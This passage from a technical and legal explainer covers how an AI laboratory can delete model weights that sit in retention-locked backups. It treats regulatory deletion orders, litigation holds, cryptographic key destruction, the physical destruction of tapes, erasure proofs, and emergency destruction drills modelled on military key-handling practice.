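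However, the encrypted file still exists, and anyone with a forgotten copy of the key could recover the whole model. The executive who signs the statement is swearing that no server or former employee has kept a copy of the 32-byte key, which is hard to know. A regulator may also be suspicious of a company that could have used a shorter lock. The case for accepting key destruction as deletion is much stronger if the ciphertext has three weeks left on its lock than if it has ten years.

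This is a legal inference, so the laboratory would be safest settling the point in writing before it signs an agreement. Everalbum's agreement rules out using any understanding or interpretation outside the order to vary its terms, so informal assurances from the regulator's staff would offer little protection. The laboratory should ask for a clause requiring it to destroy every copy of the key by the deadline and delete the ciphertext when the lock expires. If the order is already final, the laboratory should destroy the key on time, disclose the remaining ciphertext in its sworn statement and ask for a formal modification.

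### What European regulators can order

In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced by national authorities that coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, deals among other things with models trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), the possible remedies in EDPB Opinion 28/2024 include a fine, a temporary limit on processing, and erasure of part of the dataset, the entire training dataset, the AI model itself, or both the entire dataset and the model. An authority considering erasure of a model must look at the facts and whether erasure would be proportionate, including whether retraining is possible. Another law firm's summary, CMS's *EDPB Opinion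 28/2024*, mentions retraining but not erasure of the model. Erasure is therefore best understood as a power for serious cases. The opinion advises authorities and does not itself order any deletion.

Retraining gives the laboratory a lawful new model, but the locked backups still contain the old one.

The same applies to unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular information. The EDPB (2024) suggests that developers could let people report that a model repeats their personal data, then look for unlearning techniques to fix it. Unlearning changes the working model, but any checkpoint locked beforehand still contains the data. An engineer who restores that checkpoint after a ransomware attack undoes every correction made since it was locked. The laboratory therefore needs to keep a list of corrections separately from the backups and reapply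 them before anyone uses a restored model.

The EDPB also suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first. This is by far the easiest approach for backups, because data removed before training never gets into a checkpoint. Regulators can also step in early. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, citing Politico Europe, reports that the Irish authority got X to stop training on personal data that its AI agent had collected.

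In slides from April 2025, the EDPB (2025) said that the GDPR does not apply to a model that its developer has truly anonymised, and that earlier unlawful processing should not then affect the model's operation. But it added that "the bar is high". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar position in a report on ten large developers, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. A model may fall under UK data protection law if someone could extract personal data from it or use it to single out a person, and this has to be assessed case by case.

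Developers have argued that retraining a model to remove one person's data is impractical. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* records that they prefer to filter the model's output. A filter works only where the developer runs the model as a service. Weights in a backup have no filter, so a thief who obtained them could run the model without one. Hunton reports that the ICO won't let developers use technical complexity to justify breaking the law. It would probably be no more lenient with a developer who couldn't delete a backup because they had locked it for too long.

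### Personal data in backups that nobody can edit

In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how 764 organisations handle requests to delete personal data, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026). MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026) lists problems with deleting data in backups among the seven main obstacles that the EDPB found. This finding does not exempt organisations from the duty to delete, and an organisation that cites it to excuse a ten-year lock would be taking a risk.

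A customer's record in a locked database backup is a minor problem if the lock expires within weeks, nobody restores the backup in the meantime and the organisation deletes the record again after any restore. The same reasoning applies to a model with one person's data in it, but it applies poorly to a model that an authority has ordered erased in full, because a single restore brings back everything the order was meant to remove.

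While the laboratory waits for the lock on such a model to expire, it can make the copy useless to itself by withdrawing all permission to read the file and destroying the encryption key, if there is one. It can also record the date on which the lock ends and assign somebody to delete the file that day. These steps don't delete the copy, but they give it evidence to show an authority, which has to judge whether the laboratory is complying as fast as it can.

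### When the law forbids deletion

In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep potentially relevant evidence. Its lawyers issue a litigation hold, telling staff not to delete it. A court can also order a company to keep particular material. Model weights could easily be relevant, for example in a dispute over whether a model has memorised a copyrighted book or why it gave dangerous advice.

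Destroying a key while a preservation duty applies destroys the evidence, even though the locked file is untouched and its hash still matches. A court would probably treat this like shredding a document, even if the shreds were kept. The retention lock does not help, because it covers only the ciphertext. The laboratory therefore has to ask its lawyers whether a hold covers the model before it destroys any key, and the lawyers need to be reachable as quickly as the key's custodians.

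Automatic deletion is more likely to violate a preservation order than a deliberate order to delete. Suppose a laboratory encrypts each day's checkpoint under a new key and keeps only the last 30 keys, as in the scheme adapted from Boneh and Lipton. If the hold takes ten days to reach the engineer who runs the key server, the laboratory loses ten checkpoints without anyone deciding to destroy them. With a cloud key service, the laboratory can cancel a deletion request if the hold arrives during the waiting period.

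Deletion and preservation duties can also cover the same model. Under Everalbum's order, the company may keep a model that evidence rules require it to preserve, but within 30 days after that duty ends it must swear that it has deleted the model. A compliance lock is therefore a poor way to implement a litigation hold. If the laboratory locks the model for a year when the case begins and the parties settle after a month, the file remains for another 335 days, 305 of them past the deadline. A storage system's legal hold has no fixed end, so the laboratory can lift it when the case closes. If the laboratory combines that hold with the renewed 22-day lock, it can delete the model eight days before the deadline.

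A hold on a dangerous model is harder, because the laboratory has to keep weights it wants to destroy as soon as possible. It can ask the court to narrow the duty, for instance to one copy instead of six, or to test results and logs instead of the weights. If the court insists on the weights, the parties could split the key. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the laboratory might hold two shares, the other side two and a neutral expert one. Neither side could then open the model alone or make it unrecoverable by destroying its own shares, since three would survive. The custodians must also suspend any standing instruction to destroy their shares in an emergency, unless the court has agreed in advance to an exception for an event such as an armed raid.

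### Rules that require readable records

Some records must stay readable for years, even if no one sues. Under the SEC's rule for broker-dealers, for example, a firm that kept its trading records in locked storage but destroyed the encryption key before the required period ended would break the rule, even though every file was still there. The SEC's newer alternative to locked storage doesn't help, because the firm must be able to re-create the original record, and it can't do that from ciphertext without the key. Cryptographic erasure is therefore unsuitable for records covered by such a rule until the period ends.

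The rule would rarely cover model weights, though a broker-dealer that trades using its own model might need legal advice on whether the model is part of a record it must keep. For most laboratories, the relevant records are those about the model. Everalbum, for instance, must keep for five years each record needed to show that it complied with its order. These would include the logs showing when it destroyed a model, so a laboratory under a similar order must not encrypt the logs under the same key as the weights.

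## Carrying out, proving and rehearsing the deletion

A laboratory that may have to swear a model is gone needs a procedure for finding and destroying every copy, and records that an outsider can check. It also needs to rehearse the procedure, because the steps are easy to get wrong and a real deletion allows only one attempt.

### A planned deletion, step by step

When nobody is about to seize the weights, staff can take the steps in the safest order:

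1. Confirm who ordered the deletion and that no preservation duty applies. The order should identify the checkpoint by its hash, because engineers reuse file names. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise checking with privacy and records officers before wiping anything.
2. List every copy and every key. The copies include compressed versions, scratch files, tapes and models loaded in memory. The keys include the wrapped data key, the master key, its spare shares and any backups of the HSM.
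3. Stop every job that writes new copies or renews locks, and check that the deletion dates have stopped moving.
4. Remove the live copies by shutting down the machines that run the model and erasing their disks.
5. Destroy the keys, including the spares.
6. Retrieve the offline tapes and drives and destroy them.
7. Record which locked ciphertext remains, where it is and when each lock ends.
8. Delete that ciphertext on the day its lock ends, and check that it has gone.

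Staff delete the live copies before they destroy the keys because a machine that still has the model in memory can save a new, unencrypted copy after the key is destroyed. While the key exists, staff can also decrypt a file they are unsure about on an isolated machine to see whether the order covers it.

For steps 1, 3 and 7, staff can look up the details of each locked file in S3. The sample response in AWS's support article includes the lock's mode, its end date and any legal hold. It also includes a replication status of "PENDING", which means S3 has not finished copying the file to another bucket. An engineer who sees this status during a deletion should add the second bucket to the list.

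Step 8 is easy to get wrong because a delete request without a version ID only hides the file. According to AWS, automatic clean-up rules also still hide current versions on schedule, but they don't permanently delete older versions that a lock protects. Somebody should therefore list every version in the bucket after the lock ends to check that none remain.

### One checkpoint on a timeline

Suppose a laboratory has three copies of a two-terabyte checkpoint. The live copy is on a server, another is in cloud storage under the 22-day lock worked out earlier, and the third is on a tape in a vault four hours away. The renewal script ran just before the decision, so the lock has the full 22 days left.

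In the encrypted version of the example, one data key encrypts all three copies. An HSM holds the master key that decrypts the data key. Five custodians each hold a share of a spare master key, which any three shares can rebuild. The table assumes that staff take an hour to confirm the order and that the third custodian to destroy a share does so two hours later.

| Time since the decision | What happens | Usable copies if unencrypted | Usable copies if encrypted |
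|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The laboratory decides to delete | 3 | 3 |
| Hour 1 | Staff confirm the order and stop the renewals | 3 | 3 |
| Hour 2 | Staff shut down the server, erase the HSM's key and start overwriting the live copy | 3 | 3, because the shares still work |
| Hour 3 | The third custodian destroys a share | 3 | 0 |
| Just after hour 4 | The overwriting ends | 2 | 0 |
| Hour 24 | Staff burn the tape | 1 | 0 |
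| Day 22 | The lock ends and staff delete the cloud copy | 0 | 0 |

The last byte is deleted on day 22 with or without encryption, but the time to destroy is three hours with encryption and 22 days without it. The laboratory can withdraw everyone's permission to read the unencrypted cloud copy at hour 1, which helps, but an intruder with an administrator's login can restore that permission.

These figures assume that the list of copies was complete. If an engineer finds an unencrypted scratch copy on day 9, destroying the encrypted checkpoint took nine days, even if the records showed it as destroyed at hour 3.

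### Destroying tapes and drives

Burning is a good way to destroy the tape. Chandramouli and Hibbard also list melting and disintegration, which breaks the material into particles or dissolves it. They warn that bending a device or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read.

A degausser, which erases magnetic media with a strong magnetic field, is quicker than a furnace but less dependable. Newer magnetic media are harder to erase, so an old degausser may be too weak. It may also break a drive without erasing the data, so that staff wrongly assume the drive is blank. Degaussers don't erase flash memory.

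Chandramouli and Hibbard would use shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because modern media store so much data in a small area. An LTO-9 cartridge, a common type of backup tape, stores 18 terabytes on about a kilometre of half-inch tape, or roughly 1.4 megabytes per square millimetre. A scrap five millimetres square holds about 34 megabytes. That is one part in 59,000 of a two-terabyte checkpoint and worth little to a thief without the rest. But the same scrap could hold about a million copies of a 32-byte key. Shredding is so much riskier for a tape that holds key backups than for one that holds weights that the laboratory should burn any tape that might hold both.

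A drive that holds a checkpoint often holds other people's files too. The built-in erase commands usually wipe the whole drive, and ordinary overwriting can miss fragments of the checkpoint. Unless the checkpoint has its own encryption key that staff can destroy, they have to move the other files before wiping the drive.

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe routines that overwrite a disk up to 39 times, and advise against them because the repetition adds very little protection. The final version of their NIST guidelines leaves out the detailed techniques for each kind of device and refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications or a standard that the organisation has approved. The laboratory should choose one of these in advance.

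### What each kind of evidence can show

A deletion leaves several kinds of record, and each covers only part of it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key service's log | Who asked for the key's deletion, and when | Data keys that servers had already unwrapped |
| HSM's own record | The device erased its copy of the key | Backups of the device and keys it released earlier |
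| Failed attempt to restore | The usual route to the weights no longer works | Copies of the key that the usual route doesn't use |
| Certificate of destruction | Which cartridges or drives staff destroyed, by serial number | What was on them, and whether others exist |
| Witness's signature | A second person watched the destruction | Anything that happened outside the room |
| Listing of the bucket after the lock ends | No version of the file remains there | Other buckets and accounts, and the provider's disks |

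For decades, the military has used witnesses and signed certificates when destroying encryption keys. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements*, an instruction from the 1990s, requires one official to destroy the material and another to watch. Neither may sign until the destruction is complete and they have checked the machine and the area around it for leftover pieces. Users normally have to destroy a key within 12 hours of its replacement and keep the record for two years.

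The same instruction made an exception for aircrews who took keys on missions from which they would probably not return the paperwork. They signed a receipt stating that they understood the rules for destroying the keys, and the issuing office filed it with the real destruction certificates, although it did not prove that the keys had been destroyed. The Air Force called this "presumed destruction". A laboratory does much the same if it lends a model to an outside evaluator and files the evaluator's promise to delete it, so it should keep such promises separate from its records of the copies it destroyed itself.

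None of this evidence can rule out an unknown copy. An unlisted copy has no certificate, witness or log entry, and it remains intact even when staff complete every step.

A laboratory can estimate how many copies it has missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search for copies separately. Suppose the first finds 20, the second finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20 copies, or 75%, so its 18 are probably about 75% of the total, which makes the total about 24. Together the teams have found 23, so about one copy is probably still missing.

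The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every copy is equally easy to find. Both teams might overlook the same backup server, and the figures won't include a copy that an employee has hidden at home. The estimate is therefore useful for deciding whether to keep searching, but it doesn't support a sworn statement that the model is gone.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Computer scientists have a stricter form of evidence for a single device, called a proof of secure erasure. A verifier fills the device's memory with random data and then checks that the data is there. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with no spare memory must have overwritten whatever it held before. The formal definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires that, at some point in every successful run, a variable in the verifier's memory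 equals one in the device's memory and is as large as all the memory the device can write to.

In the simplest version, the verifier sends the random data and the device sends it back. For a two-terabyte disk, this takes more than four hours, about twice as long as overwriting the disk. The method suits a server that an intruder may have altered, since it doesn't depend on the server's report that it has wiped itself.

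A dishonest device could cheat by forwarding the random data to a second machine, keeping the weights, and fetching the answer when the verifier asks for it. Most designs that rely only on software therefore assume that the device cannot communicate with anyone during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves three protocols secure under a weaker assumption, that the link to the second machine is relatively slow. Anyone using them would have to be sure that the link is slow enough. Inside a data centre, where machines have very fast connections, that may be harder than disconnecting the server from the network.

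*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several other designs, which differ in how much memory they erase and how much computation they need. The DFKP protocol erases the whole memory and has a formal security proof. The KK protocol needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only one device at one moment, so it can't rule out a copy that left the device earlier or a later restore from tape. It also covers only memory that the device can write to, which excludes the part of a flash drive that users can't reach. A laboratory could reasonably use such a proof on the machines that ran a dangerous model, after listing them all by other means.

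### What an unprepared crew managed to destroy

In April 2001, a Chinese fighter jet hit a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed at a Chinese air base with 24 people on board. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) draws on the full report of the Navy and NSA investigation. The investigators thought the 40 minutes between the collision and the landing were enough for the crew to destroy or throw out everything sensitive. A crew member said they had only about 20 minutes, because they did not start until the pilot had decided to land.

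The emergency plan told the crew to shred or jettison sensitive papers and destroy equipment with an axe. The plane had no shredder, and its axe was blunt with a short handle. The crew tore paper by hand, stamped on laptops and bent them over a chair, which was not enough to prevent the data from being recovered. Sixteen cryptographic keys stayed on board, along with nearly a month's supply of top-secret keys not needed for the mission. The crew had no complete inventory, so investigators had to reconstruct from memory what China might have seen.

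The crew did manage to erase the memory of the plane's encryption devices, which required no tools. This supports relying on key erasure in an emergency, because overwriting a two-terabyte checkpoint at the disk speed assumed earlier would be only about 15% complete after 20 minutes.

The investigators blamed the lack of means, procedures and training more than the crew. CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* reports that a Navy investigation also found no fault with the crew and recommended regular emergency destruction drills. Replacing one exposed key, which 250,000 people used to authenticate GPS data, took nearly two weeks. A laboratory can't make a stolen model useless by replacing it, so it has more reason to prepare.

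### Preparing for an emergency

US defence sites are still expected to have emergency destruction plans. STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026), a security checklist entry, rates the lack of one as a medium-severity finding. Navy Reserve Forces Command's *Emergency Action Plan for Classified Material and Communications Security Material* (2024) is an example of such a plan, for a vault of encryption keys and equipment in Norfolk, Virginia.

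The command matches the amount of destruction to the threat. When a threat is only possible, staff reduce what they hold, starting with expired keys and reserves beyond current needs. When an attack is probable within days, they destroy everything not essential to current work as a precaution. They destroy the rest only when an attack is imminent, and by then little is left to destroy. A laboratory could likewise destroy old intermediate checkpoints and their keys at the first sign of trouble.

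Under the plan, the commander or a designated officer gives the order and can authorise the managers of the key vault to begin without waiting for specific instructions. If the managers are away, the commander can assign anyone on the staff in their place. These rules are much looser than the votes described earlier, and an impostor could abuse them, but the people involved are already inside a guarded building.

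Staff follow printed cards. Each card lists the number of people, the clearance and the tools required, then the steps, with spaces for serial numbers and signatures. On several cards, staff press a button to erase a device's keys, then smash the device with a sledgehammer as a second layer of protection. If a power cut prevents the erasure, they carry the keys away or, in an extreme emergency, burn or break them. The vault holds the hammer, the lighters and a metal bin for burning.

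An AI laboratory's emergency procedure could follow the same pattern:

1. The officer on call, or a named deputy at the site, gives the order.
2. Staff erase the keys in the site's HSM.
3. They cut the power to every machine that has the model in memory.
4. They erase or remove any unencrypted drives and any key shares at the site, then leave.
5. Colleagues elsewhere block access to the cloud copies and stop the renewals.
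6. When everyone is safe, staff take an inventory, report what they did not destroy, and wait for the remaining locks to end.

Staff erase the keys first here because this takes seconds and they may be interrupted at any point. They won't have time to call a lawyer, so the laboratory has to check in advance for any legal duty to preserve a model, and remove the card for any model it must keep.

The laboratory may not have to lose the model. If enough key shares are at other sites, erasing the HSM's key makes the seized ciphertext unreadable, and custodians can rebuild the key later. They need to destroy their shares only if the attackers might reach those too. This makes the order to erase the key much easier to give, since in a false alarm the laboratory loses a few days of work instead of the model.

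A fire calls for the opposite response. Navy Reserve Forces Command tells staff to secure classified material if they safely can and otherwise shut the vault door without locking it, so that firefighters can get in. Nobody may risk death or injury to protect the material. A laboratory that used the same alarm for every emergency might destroy its keys in a fire, just when it needed the surviving backups.

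The command ranks accurate reporting second only to the destruction itself. Its sample message lists what staff destroyed, how thoroughly, and which items they presume compromised because they didn't finish destroying them. A laboratory's certificate should have a similar space for listing the remaining copies, or the signer will be tempted to leave them out.

### Rehearsing the restore

In the first rehearsal, staff restore a checkpoint from the locked copy alone, with the main network's logins switched off as they might be after an attack. They measure the time until the restored model answers test questions correctly, and compare the hash of every restored file with the original record.

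Each restore of a dangerous model is another chance to steal it, so the laboratory can test its backup system by restoring a harmless model of the same size. It can check the dangerous model's backup by verifying the hashes of the ciphertext and the wrapped key, and test the master key by unwrapping a dummy data key. If the dangerous model restored properly when the laboratory first backed it up, these checks should reveal later damage without anyone decrypting the model.

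### Rehearsing the deletion against the clock

For the second rehearsal, the laboratory creates a two-terabyte dummy checkpoint with its own master key and key shares, and sends it through the normal training and backup systems. After a month, it orders the deletion without warning and times it. Staff who took no part in the deletion then search for surviving copies by hash and try to restore the model from whatever they find. The dummy should have the normal 22-day lock, so that the rehearsal ends by deleting files that were actually locked.

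| Rehearsal | What to measure | Worrying result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | Time until the model works | Longer than the laboratory can wait | Slow connection, missing tape drive or custodians who are hard to reach |
| Restore | Hash of every file | A missing or altered file | The renewal script skipped a file, or somebody changed it |
| Restore | Logins that staff used | Any from the main directory | An intruder there could block recovery |
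| Deletion | Time until the third share is gone | Hours longer than planned | Nobody can reach the approvers or custodians quickly |
| Deletion | Lock dates over the following days | Dates still moving | A forgotten login can renew the lock |
| Deletion | Copies found afterwards | Any file missing from the list | An unrecorded backup or scratch disk |
| Deletion | Attempts to open the ciphertext | One succeeds | A surviving key in a cache, an HSM backup or the file itself |

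Unannounced drills are a better test, because staff who know that a drill is coming will tidy up beforehand. *Emergency Plan*, part of a US Army course on protecting encryption material, calls for a schedule of unannounced exercises and a yearly review of the plan and everyone's duties. Navy Reserve Forces Command trains its key managers every year and keeps a signed log of each exercise.

Without such a routine, training can lapse for decades. After North Korea captured the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968, US crews were supposed to train in emergency destruction. When the EP-3 came down 33 years later, only one person on board had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill.

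A few successful drills are weak evidence that the next attempt will work. If a laboratory passes ten in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a procedure that fails that often would pass all ten about 5% of the time. At one drill every three months, ten drills take two and a half years. Staff can gather evidence faster by rehearsing the riskiest steps separately, for example by phoning the custodians at random hours each week and recording how long they take to answer.
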